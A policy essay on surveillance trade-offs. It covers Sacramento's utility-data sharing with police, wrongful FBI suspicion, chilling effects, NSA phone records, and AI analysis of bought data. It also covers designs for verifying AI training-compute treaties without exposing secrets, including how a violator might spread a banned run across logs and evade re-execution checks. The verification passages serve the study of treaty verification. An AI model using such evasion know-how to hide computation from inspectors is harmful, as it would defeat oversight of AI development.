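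That gap is too large to be chance, but it doesn't prove profiling, because illegal growing may be more common in some communities than in others. Police can't learn how common it is in each community from their own seizures if they choose whom to check by ethnicity. For example, if 2,000 Asian and 8,000 other households have high bills, and 2 per cent of each group grow illegally, officers who check only the Asian households will find 40 growers and miss the other 160. Their choice of whom to check will then seem justified, because every grower they found was Asian.

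There is some evidence that they did single out Asian residents. According to the complaint, an officer removed the non-Asian names from a SMUD list before passing it on, and an analyst left out homes in a mostly white neighbourhood. One analyst described a suspicious home as "4k, Asian". The warning letters went out only in English and Chinese.

SMUD's *Opposition to Petitioners' Verified Writ of Mandate* (2025) argues that an analyst mentioned ethnicity in a 2017 email because a tip to police had already described the suspects as Asian. It also questions whether a text message highlighting "Asian" customers was authentic, and denies that the utility had any part in removing names from the list. The explanation about the tip is reasonable for a description of a particular suspect. It is less convincing for another remark in the same email, where the analyst found it "interesting" that credit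 records linked several Asian people to an address, because their ethnicity is no evidence that any of them grows cannabis.

The court never decided whether there had been discriminatory profiling, because the final arguments were about privacy. The utility, SMUD, argues in its *Notice of Motion to Strike or, Alternatively, to Tax Costs* (2026) that the other side abandoned the discrimination theory after years of searching for evidence.

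### Two visits to Alfonso Nguyen

Alfonso Nguyen, a college counsellor who came to the United States from Vietnam, has never grown cannabis. He lives with his elderly mother in a house he has owned since 2001. A spinal cord injury limits his movement and makes it hard for his body to control its temperature, so he charges an electric wheelchair at home and runs the heating or air conditioning almost constantly to avoid serious medical problems.

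In *Declaration of Alfonso Nguyen in Support of Petition for Writ of Mandate*, Nguyen (2025) describes under oath two visits from sheriff's deputies. On 29 May 2020, two deputies came to his gate and demanded to search the house. One told him that the Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD) had reported his high electricity use, and accused him of growing marijuana. When Nguyen asked for a warrant, the deputy called him a liar, put a hand over his holstered gun and threatened to come back with a warrant and arrest him. SMUD at first denied giving the sheriff's office his data, then admitted it a few days later.

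EFF reports that two other deputies had come to the house a few years earlier, at about nine in the evening. Nguyen refused to let them in without a warrant, but one pushed past him and searched the house, finding nothing. EFF believes SMUD's data prompted this visit too, but no deputy is on record saying so.

Neither visit would appear in the city's figures, because county deputies made them without a warrant. Success rates for warrants therefore leave out some of the worst experiences of innocent people. Nguyen's case also shows how a general test can harm one group more than others, since people with some disabilities need more power than their neighbours and can't cut back.

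### What the court decided

EFF sued SMUD, the city and its police chief in September 2022 on behalf of a community group called the Asian American Liberation Network and a SMUD customer named Khurshid Khoja. Nguyen joined the case later. California law forbids publicly owned utilities from disclosing customers' electricity data, with a few exceptions. One exception covers police requests that relate to an "ongoing investigation", and SMUD had printed those words on the form it gave officers.

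On 20 November 2025, Judge Shelleyanne Chang ruled that the routine requests did not qualify. Police were asking for data on whole zip codes in the hope of finding evidence, without any report of a crime there. The city had argued that its long campaign against illegal growing was an ongoing investigation. If the judge had accepted that, the exception would have covered almost anything the police were generally interested in.

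She also rejected SMUD's argument that customers had consented. SMUD's privacy policy mentioned police requests, and customers could pay about $145, plus $14 a month, for a traditional meter instead of a smart one. Only about 700 customers had traditional meters, compared with 750,000 smart meters in use. Customers could not choose another electricity company.

EFF won less than it wanted. The Sacramento County Superior Court's *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026) orders SMUD to stop handing over zip-code lists when there is no ongoing investigation, but doesn't stop police from asking about a particular suspect's home. The court ruled in favour of the city and its police chief, found that the community group had no standing to sue, and dismissed the claim that the searches violated the state constitution. The city had relied on a 1999 decision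 in which a California court found no reasonable expectation of privacy in how much electricity a house uses.

The protection therefore rests on a statute, which the state legislature could weaken. But the order has worked so far, according to EFF, which says the practice has ended. By March 2026 the two sides were arguing over legal costs, and there was no known appeal. EFF's side wanted about $2.1 million in fees for more than four years of work, including reviewing nearly 100,000 pages. A household that received a mistaken warning letter could hardly have brought such a case on its own.

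### Radiation checks at Muslim sites

In December 2005 the magazine *U.S. News & World Report* revealed that federal officials had been secretly checking Muslim sites for radiation since the attacks of 11 September 2001, looking for a terrorist nuclear bomb. They checked more than 100 mosques, homes, businesses and warehouses in the Washington area, and made similar checks in at least five other cities. At the programme's peak, three vehicles checked about 120 sites a day in Washington. The FBI had drawn up the list of sites, nearly all of which were Muslim.

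Officials sometimes drove into private car parks and driveways without a warrant to take readings. They said they didn't need one because visitors and delivery drivers could enter the same places. Some lawyers disagreed, citing *Kyllo*. The Justice Department denied targeting Muslims as such and said investigators were following intelligence about threats.

Nobody has reported that the checks found a bomb. If there was no bomb to find, every alarm was false. Radiation detectors do give false alarms, because some medical treatments make patients slightly radioactive for days. The checks revealed very little about the people inside, most of whom never knew about them. The main harm was unequal treatment, since officials seem to have often relied on religion when they should have relied on evidence to choose whom to check. Detectors at ports and border crossings, by contrast, check vehicles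 regardless of the driver's religion.

### Two innocent men and the FBI

Targeted monitoring affects fewer people than bulk monitoring, but a mistake can harm each of them far more. In autumn 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, killing five people. The FBI looked at more than 1,000 possible suspects, almost all of whom were innocent even if several people were involved in the attack.

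Steven Hatfill, a doctor and former army biodefence researcher, attracted attention because he knew a lot about biological weapons, had written an unpublished novel about a biological attack, had made false claims about his qualifications, and had been taking an antibiotic that works against anthrax. None of this showed that he had handled the spores, and his army research was on viruses, whereas anthrax is caused by a bacterium. The clues were also less independent than they looked, because a professional interest in biological attacks could explain most of them.

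In August 2002, Attorney General John Ashcroft called Hatfill a "person of interest" on television. The term has no legal definition, so Hatfill had no charge to contest. Agents searched his flat and followed him openly for months, and one of them drove over his foot. He lost his job at Louisiana State University after the Justice Department told the university not to use him on department-funded projects.

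Hatfill sued, and in 2008 the government settled for about $5.8 million. It formally cleared him that August, six years after Ashcroft's remark. By then the FBI had concluded that another army scientist, Bruce Ivins, was responsible. Ivins had killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. A National Research Council review later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

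The case of Steve Kurtz, an art professor in Buffalo, New York, made amateur biologists wary of the FBI. In May 2004 he woke to find that his wife had died in her sleep, and called the emergency services. The responders saw laboratory equipment and dishes of bacteria, which Kurtz used in exhibitions about biotechnology. They had some reason to ask questions, because the death was unexplained and the house contained a laboratory. Agents detained him for most of a day, searched the house in protective suits, and took his computers, his manuscripts and his wife's body.

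Tests soon showed that the bacteria were harmless and that Kurtz's wife had died of heart failure. Prosecutors still charged him and Robert Ferrell, the geneticist who had helped him get the bacteria, with mail and wire fraud over an order worth $256. Each faced up to 20 years in prison. Ferrell, who was seriously ill, pleaded guilty to a minor offence and paid a $500 fine. A judge dismissed the charges against Kurtz in April 2008, almost four years after his wife's death.

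Both investigations began with clues that justified some inquiry, but officials didn't drop the cases when the evidence didn't get stronger. The base rate explains why so many people come under suspicion, but officials' reluctance to admit a mistake probably has more to do with why some remain under suspicion for years.

### Do people avoid lawful reading and research?

People who are never flagged may also change their behaviour. The best-known evidence for this chilling effect comes from June 2013, when newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's documents about American internet surveillance. Public knowledge of the surveillance changed suddenly that month without a sudden change in the surveillance itself, so researchers could compare what people read before and after.

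In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney studied 32 months of views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs. He took the subjects from a list of keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. Monthly views fell by about 20 per cent after the 2013 revelations about NSA surveillance, and a rising trend turned into a falling one. Groups of less sensitive articles did not show the same drop.

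Penney's result has two main weaknesses. First, his figures included visits from computers but not from mobile phones, while many readers were switching to phones. The comparison articles should correct for some of that, but only if their readers switched at the same rate. Second, the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 had probably raised interest in terrorism just before the revelations, so some decline would have followed anyway.

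In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2017), Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker used Google data on 282 search terms in 11 countries. They had people rate how likely each term was to get them into trouble with the American government, and how embarrassing it would be if others found out. In the United States, searches fell mainly for terms people thought might get them into trouble with the government. In other countries, searches for personally sensitive terms fell too.

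The fall was only a few per cent, much smaller than the one Penney found. Google publishes each term's share of searches, not the number, so a term's share can fall because people search more for other things. Some worried users may also have moved to search engines that don't keep records and kept reading the same material. Still, the ratings predicted which searches would fall, which is hard to explain without some fear of surveillance.

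Other evidence points to a smaller effect. Sören Preibusch (2015), in *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden*, found that public interest in the surveillance faded quickly and that people did little more than before to protect their privacy. Both findings can be true, since avoiding a risky search takes less effort than learning to use privacy software.

Surveys usually produce higher numbers. In a late 2013 survey of more than 500 American writers by the writers' organisation PEN America, about one in six said they had avoided writing or speaking about a subject because of surveillance. Worried writers may have been more likely to reply. Elizabeth Stoycheff partly avoided this problem in *Under Surveillance* (2016) by running an experiment on 255 people, some of whom read a reminder that the government monitors the internet. The reminder made some participants less willing to express an opinion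 they believed most others rejected, especially those who thought surveillance was justified. But they were reacting to an invented Facebook post, and people may behave differently among friends.

None of these studies is about scientists, who matter most if the hazard is a technology. In *Caught in the Crossfire*, Xie and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 1,300 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities, after a Justice Department campaign against Chinese theft of technology led to several failed prosecutions. They found that 72 per cent did not feel safe as researchers and 42 per cent were afraid to conduct research. Those who felt threatened may again have been more likely to answer, but the numbers are high enough to be worrying even with that bias.

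Dias and colleagues (2010) studied scientists' behaviour rather than their feelings, comparing research on anthrax and Ebola before and after the United States tightened its rules on dangerous pathogens in 2001 and 2002. More people published on both subjects afterwards, probably because the government was spending much more on biodefence. But scientists also left the field faster than before, and each published paper cost two to five times as much in research grants. Any sudden rise in funding would have caused some of that increase, because new laboratories take years to produce results. The study suggests that funding can keep a closely monitored field growing, though this would do little for scientists without grants.

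## Can monitoring be designed to reveal less and be harder to abuse?

People who fear monitoring often worry about function creep, in which officials later use a monitoring system or its records for purposes other than the one that justified it. During the Vietnam War, for example, a US Army intelligence programme called CONUS Intel spied on domestic civil rights, anti-war and feminist groups. According to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, it had about 1,500 agents and held files on at least 100,000 people. Sacramento's electricity records, which the utility collected for billing, are a milder example.

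This can happen even when officials act in good faith. Once the records exist, using them for a second purpose is easy, and that purpose is usually respectable.

### The phone-records programme

After the 11 September 2001 attacks, the US National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting records of a large share of Americans' phone calls to look for terrorists' contacts. The records included the numbers and time of each call, but not what people said. From 2006 the NSA relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. The government persuaded a secret court that everyone's records were relevant because investigators might need any of them to trace a suspect's contacts.

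Phone companies sent new records every day, and the NSA kept them for five years. Analysts who had reasonable grounds to link a number to terrorism could look up its contacts, the contacts' contacts and one further step. If each number had 75 contacts and none overlapped, one search would reach:

75 + 75² + 75³ = 427,575 numbers

The NSA did not always follow the requirement for reasonable grounds. In early 2009 the government told the court that the agency had been checking each day's records against a list of 17,835 numbers, only 1,935 of which met the standard.

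The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency that reviews counter-terrorism programmes, examined the results with access to classified files. In January 2014 it reported finding no case in which the phone records made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States. The records had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown terrorism suspect, but he was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway.

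Three of the five members concluded that the law did not authorise the programme and that the government should end it. Rachel Brand, one of the two who dissented, thought that counting past successes was too narrow a test for a tool that might matter in a future emergency. Her point is fair for rare threats, but the same argument could justify keeping almost any database. The government also had a strong incentive to show the board its best cases.

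Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015 and replaced it with a narrower system. The NSA stopped using that system in early 2019, and the legal authority for it lapsed in March 2020.

### Searching bought data with AI

The government can now buy much of the data it might once have collected itself. Phone apps and advertising companies gather records of people's movements and browsing, and data brokers sell them. Bang and Gallagher, in *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI's role in mass surveillance*, report that US agencies, including the Defense Department, buy these records. The agencies maintain that the Supreme Court's warrant rule for phone location data applies when they compel a company to hand records over, but not when they buy them.

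In 2020 the news site Motherboard reported that US Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* points out that if only 1 per cent of the users were American, the military was collecting sensitive data on nearly a million Americans.

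Purchased phone location data might help an agency find hidden work, for example by showing that several phones travel regularly between a chemical supplier and an empty farm. But to notice this, the agency would need data on the movements of everyone in the area.

The cost of analysts' time once limited such searches. An analyst who takes five minutes to read a file would need about 83,000 hours, or more than 40 years of full-time work, to read one file on each of a million households. If an AI system can read each file for one cent, the same search would cost $10,000.

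Deleting names from a database protects people less than it used to. Older software matched datasets through a shared detail such as a name or phone number, and analysts had to sort the material first. Just Security explains that large language models can work directly on unsorted reports, transcripts and posts. In recent studies, the models matched pseudonymous accounts to people's LinkedIn profiles and identified some participants in interviews that researchers had published with identifying details removed.

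Language models also make function creep easier. An agency that bought a system to look for hidden laboratories could use it to look for protest organisers by typing a different question. The answers may also be wrong. Just Security cites a study in which five models overestimated the chance that they were right by 20 to 60 per cent. Newer models may judge their own accuracy better, but an analyst who expects more blame for ignoring a real threat than for pursuing a false one still has a reason to trust a doubtful flag.

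Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, describes a similar trend in Britain. The campaign group thinks intelligence agencies use AI to map relationships, predict movements and choose targets, and that British law exempts them from many of the rules on AI. It had to rely on leaks, procurement notices and officials' speeches, so it can't show how often the agencies do these things or how well they work.

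American rules leave most decisions to the agencies. Under a 2024 framework, each agency judges whether a data set it has bought is sensitive enough to need extra protection. In June 2026 the Trump administration replaced President Biden's rules on AI in national security with a memorandum that requires respect for civil liberties but gives no details. Sherman (2026) argues in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?* that Congress should at least make federal law enforcement disclose what data it buys and how it uses them.

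Congress could also restrict agencies' data purchases. In 2024, the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop agencies from buying certain data they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate did not take it up. The *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026), a pending Senate bill, includes warrant protection for location, browsing and search records.

AI companies can use contracts to limit how their models are used, but this is a weak safeguard. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon prohibited using its Claude model for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to remove that restriction, saying the law already forbade such surveillance, and moved to blacklist Anthropic when it refused. By May 2026 the Pentagon had deals with eight other suppliers.

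### Collecting less and keeping it for less time

A size threshold is one of the best protections against function creep, because officials can't misuse records they never collected. The AI checks that Baker and colleagues propose include one, which would keep a student with a few chips out of the records.

But people can split a large project into small ones, much as some customers of American banks split cash deposits to avoid the $10,000 reporting threshold. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, plan for a future in which developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. The rules would then have to cover small sites too. Many of the measures in Scher's catalogue also target small research clusters, which a threshold for large projects would exempt.

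A fixed threshold can become less suitable over time. The government set the $10,000 threshold for reporting cash transactions in the 1970s, and inflation has since pushed far more ordinary transactions above it. Thresholds for AI computing clusters have the opposite problem, because better algorithms let a cluster below the threshold do more each year.

Another way to limit what the government holds is to leave records with a business until a court orders it to disclose them. Congress chose this for phone records in 2015. The NSA needed the secret court's approval for each target, and the companies then searched their own records for that target's contacts and those contacts' contacts. Even so, orders covering 40 targets in 2017 gave the NSA more than 534 million records, counting duplicates.

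In 2018 the NSA deleted everything it had collected under the new system, because companies had sent it some records it had no right to receive. PCLOB later reported that the system had cost about $100 million and had only twice given the FBI information it didn't already have. Requiring a court order also protects people less if a business can sell the same data to an agency without one.

Deletion dates limit how far back officials can search. European sellers of explosives precursors, for example, keep business customers' details for 18 months. But a secret weapons programme can last for years, so the records that would expose it may be gone when investigators need them. Deleting a database also doesn't remove the copies and lists that an agency has already shared.

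Deletion can also hide abuse. Sacramento's utility kept few of its messages with the police, which is partly why nobody can say how many of its tips were right. An agency should therefore delete its records about the public on schedule but keep the log of its own searches for much longer.

When a surveillance law has an expiry date, the agency must periodically justify its powers, and Congress has a chance to demand changes. Goitein (2026), a lawyer at the Brennan Center, told Congress that few American surveillance powers have an expiry date. The authority for the phone-records programme had one, and lapsed when Congress did not renew it.

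An expiry date can fail to stop surveillance, as with Section 702, where existing court orders have kept collection going after the law lapsed. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* describes this as a chance for Congress to write better rules without the pressure of a deadline, but the continued collection also gives Congress less reason to hurry. A law could avoid the problem by ending the court orders on the day it expires, with a short period to wind down.

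### Letting inspectors confirm one fact

Managed access means admitting inspectors to a site but controlling what they see, so that they can confirm one fact and learn little else. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a plant's staff may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. They can also limit chemical analysis to checking for banned or controlled substances. The inspectors' instruments can compare a sample with a library of relevant chemicals and show only the matches, so inspectors don't see a company's secret ingredients.

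Covers that protect trade secrets can just as easily hide violations, so the convention lets inspectors check a random selection of rooms or buildings when the host won't show them everything. This works best for finding something large, because a small amount of evidence may be in a room they didn't pick.

Between 1996 and 2002, American, Russian and IAEA experts worked on a device that could check a nuclear warhead without revealing its design. It would measure the radiation from a sealed container and show only a green or red light, depending on whether the contents met certain conditions, such as a minimum amount of plutonium. The governments never put it into use. One difficulty was trusting the device, since one built by the warhead's owner might always show green and one built by the inspectors might secretly record the design.

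Software can examine records in a similar way and report only whether someone broke a rule. Some DNA-screening systems scramble a customer's order mathematically and compare it with a scrambled list of dangerous sequences, so the screening service never sees the order itself.

Automated review is open to abuse because whoever controls the list of targets decides what it searches for. In 2021 Apple announced software that would compare photos bound for its cloud service with known images of child abuse. Security researchers objected that governments could press the company to add other images, such as political ones, and Apple abandoned the plan the next year. People also have to check what automated review flags, and if violations are rare, most of the private material they read will belong to innocent people.

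Protected whistleblowing usually reveals even less about uninvolved people, because informants describe a violation they know about. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping such reports narrow and confidential, so that staff can disclose breaches of the agreed rules without publishing their employer's other secrets. Whistleblowing fails if few people know about the violation or if all of them are loyal.

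Whistleblowers can also expose abuse by the agencies doing the monitoring. The public learned in 2013 what the phone-records programme collected, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave documents to journalists. Contractors had little legal protection if they complained inside the government, and prosecutors charged Snowden under the Espionage Act. Any agency that monitors the public should give its staff and contractors a protected way to complain to someone outside the agency.

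### Checking a cluster without reading its code

Suppose a treaty bans unregistered training runs of more than 10²⁵ operations, and an inspector must find out whether a data centre with 10,000 H100s has carried one out. The operator doesn't want to reveal its code or its customers' data.

At 40 per cent of the chips' top speed, the banned run would take about 7 million chip-hours, and the site has 7.2 million in a 30-day month. A careful violator might spread the run over 20 months, using about 5 per cent of the chips' time and recording it as customers' work. A check could work like this:

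1. Inspectors count the chips and install seals and cameras, so that nobody can remove any unnoticed.
2. The operator logs every job and gives the inspectors a digital fingerprint of each entry, a short code calculated from the entry's contents. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the contents, but it would no longer match if someone changed them.
3. Power sensors, or devices that read the traffic between chips, show roughly how much work the chips did in total. This makes it hard to leave a job out of the log.
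4. Inspectors choose log entries at random. The operator sends the code and data for those entries to a small separate cluster that both sides have examined, which repeats the work.
5. The separate cluster reports only whether the results match the log and whether any of the work belonged to a banned run.

If 5 per cent of the entries are false and repeating the work always exposes a false one, the chance of catching the violator with n random checks is:

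1 − 0.95ⁿ

Sixty checks give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry. If repeating the work exposes only half of the false entries, the chance falls to 78 per cent, and inspectors need about 120 checks to bring it back to 95 per cent.

The separate cluster could be fairly small. If each entry covers 720 chip-hours, a cluster of 60 chips could repeat 60 entries in a month. But repeating part of a job on 60 chips may be difficult if the original used thousands at once.

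Harack and colleagues propose a larger version, a data centre that rival states have both verified. They judge that states can't verify rules on data centre computations today but could after five years of serious effort. Most of the missing parts are technical:

| Part of the check | What exists | What still needs work |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Inspections, seals and cameras | Permission to enter |
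| Fingerprinted log | The mathematics, and security features in some chips | Chips that record their work reliably even if the owner tries to interfere |
| Power sensors | Ordinary meters | A reliable way to turn power use into an estimate of computing |
| Devices that read network traffic | Possibly some suitable hardware | Trusted devices, and software that can match the traffic to the log |
| Separate cluster | Ordinary chips and buildings | Tamper-proof equipment, and tests for code written to fool the check |
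| Interviews and whistleblowers | Methods that inspectors could use now | Evidence of how often they would work |

Honest operators could also fail the check, because rounding differences can make chips give slightly different answers when they repeat the same calculation. Inspectors therefore have to decide how large a difference to allow. Allowing larger differences would reduce false accusations but may let a violator pass.

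Yes-or-no answers can still reveal secrets if inspectors ask enough questions. Twenty well-chosen questions can pick out one possibility from about a million, so both sides should agree on them beforehand. Baker and colleagues also worry about monitoring features that can enforce rules, since one government could abuse a feature that restricts another's chips. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

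### Courts, inspectors general and boards

Someone outside an agency has to check that it hasn't changed the list, lowered the threshold or kept data it should have deleted. Judges can do this before a search begins. In Britain, a 2016 law requires a judge to approve a minister's warrant for bulk interception.

A judge who hears only the government's arguments may approve too much monitoring. The secret US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court renewed the phone-records programme about every 90 days from 2006, but did not publish a full explanation of its legal reasoning until after Snowden's disclosures. Since 2015 it has been able to appoint outside lawyers to present other arguments.

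Inspectors general work inside government departments and can read classified files. In 2007 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI had repeatedly misused letters that demand phone and bank records without a judge's approval. But inspectors general depend on the president to keep their jobs, and President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025.

Independent boards can ask whether a lawful programme is worth having, as the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) did with the collection of phone records. As of late 2026, PCLOB can't conduct another such review because it has one member and needs three to act. Trump pushed its three Democrats to leave in January 2025, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). That left only Beth Williams, a Republican who serves part-time.

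Without three members, the board can't open or close projects, according to The Record, though its staff can continue work the board has already approved. Travis LeBlanc, one of the dismissed members, told Just Security that Williams can make statements in her own name but can't issue reports for the board.

LeBlanc and another dismissed member, Edward Felten, sued. A district court ruled in May 2025 that their removal was unlawful, but the D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended the ruling during the government's appeal. The appeals court later put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided a similar one (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, 2025, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*).

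According to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*, the Supreme Court ruled at the end of June 2026 that presidents have unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies. That makes the lawsuit much harder to win. In November, James (2026) was still urging the appeals court, in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, to rule for the board's independence.

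The board's staff still publish reports. In April 2026 they largely praised Section 702, and civil liberties groups questioned whether the findings were valid. Williams had also written an article urging Congress to renew the law. But PCLOB's *Events and Press* page lists a later report in which the staff criticised the lack of rigour and clarity in the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats, so they are still willing to criticise an agency they review.

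The board may soon have no members. Members can stay for up to a year after their terms end, according to Defense One (2025), and Williams will apparently reach that limit in late January 2027. The board also fell to one member in 2017, through retirements and expired terms, according to The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017). Congress could prevent such gaps by letting members serve until the Senate confirms their replacements, but after the Supreme Court's ruling it probably can't stop a president from dismissing them.

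### Can anyone oversee a secret programme?

Critics object that secrecy keeps all of these bodies from working. Agencies control much of what their overseers see, and most people under surveillance never learn of it and so can't complain. In March 2013 the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, told a Senate hearing that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. Three months later, documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that it did.

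The public often can't find out how the government interprets the law. Guariglia (2026), an analyst at EFF, told Congress that the legal interpretations behind mass surveillance are mostly classified. An article listed on Just Security's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA)* page accuses the Trump administration of breaking the law to hide a court's criticism of how agencies used Section 702.

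Agencies have good reason to hide the names of targets and the limits of their sensors, but they could still publish their legal reasoning, the number of people whose records they search and the number of real cases they find. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board published a detailed account of the results of the NSA's phone records programme, which contradicted officials who had said the programme was vital.

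That reply is convincing only if overseers can see everything, publish their conclusions and keep their jobs afterwards. The board also wrote its report after a leak had made the programme public. Before the leak, it had run for years with a court's approval and the knowledge of some members of Congress.

Under a treaty, each government can examine the monitoring equipment before agreeing to its use, but citizens normally can't examine their own government's monitoring software. A government could let independent researchers test, on invented data, the programs it uses to search power or purchase records, and publish the thresholds for flagging a record. Some offenders would then try to stay below the thresholds, so publishing them would suit searches for large data centres, which can't easily cut their power use, better than searches for small laboratories.
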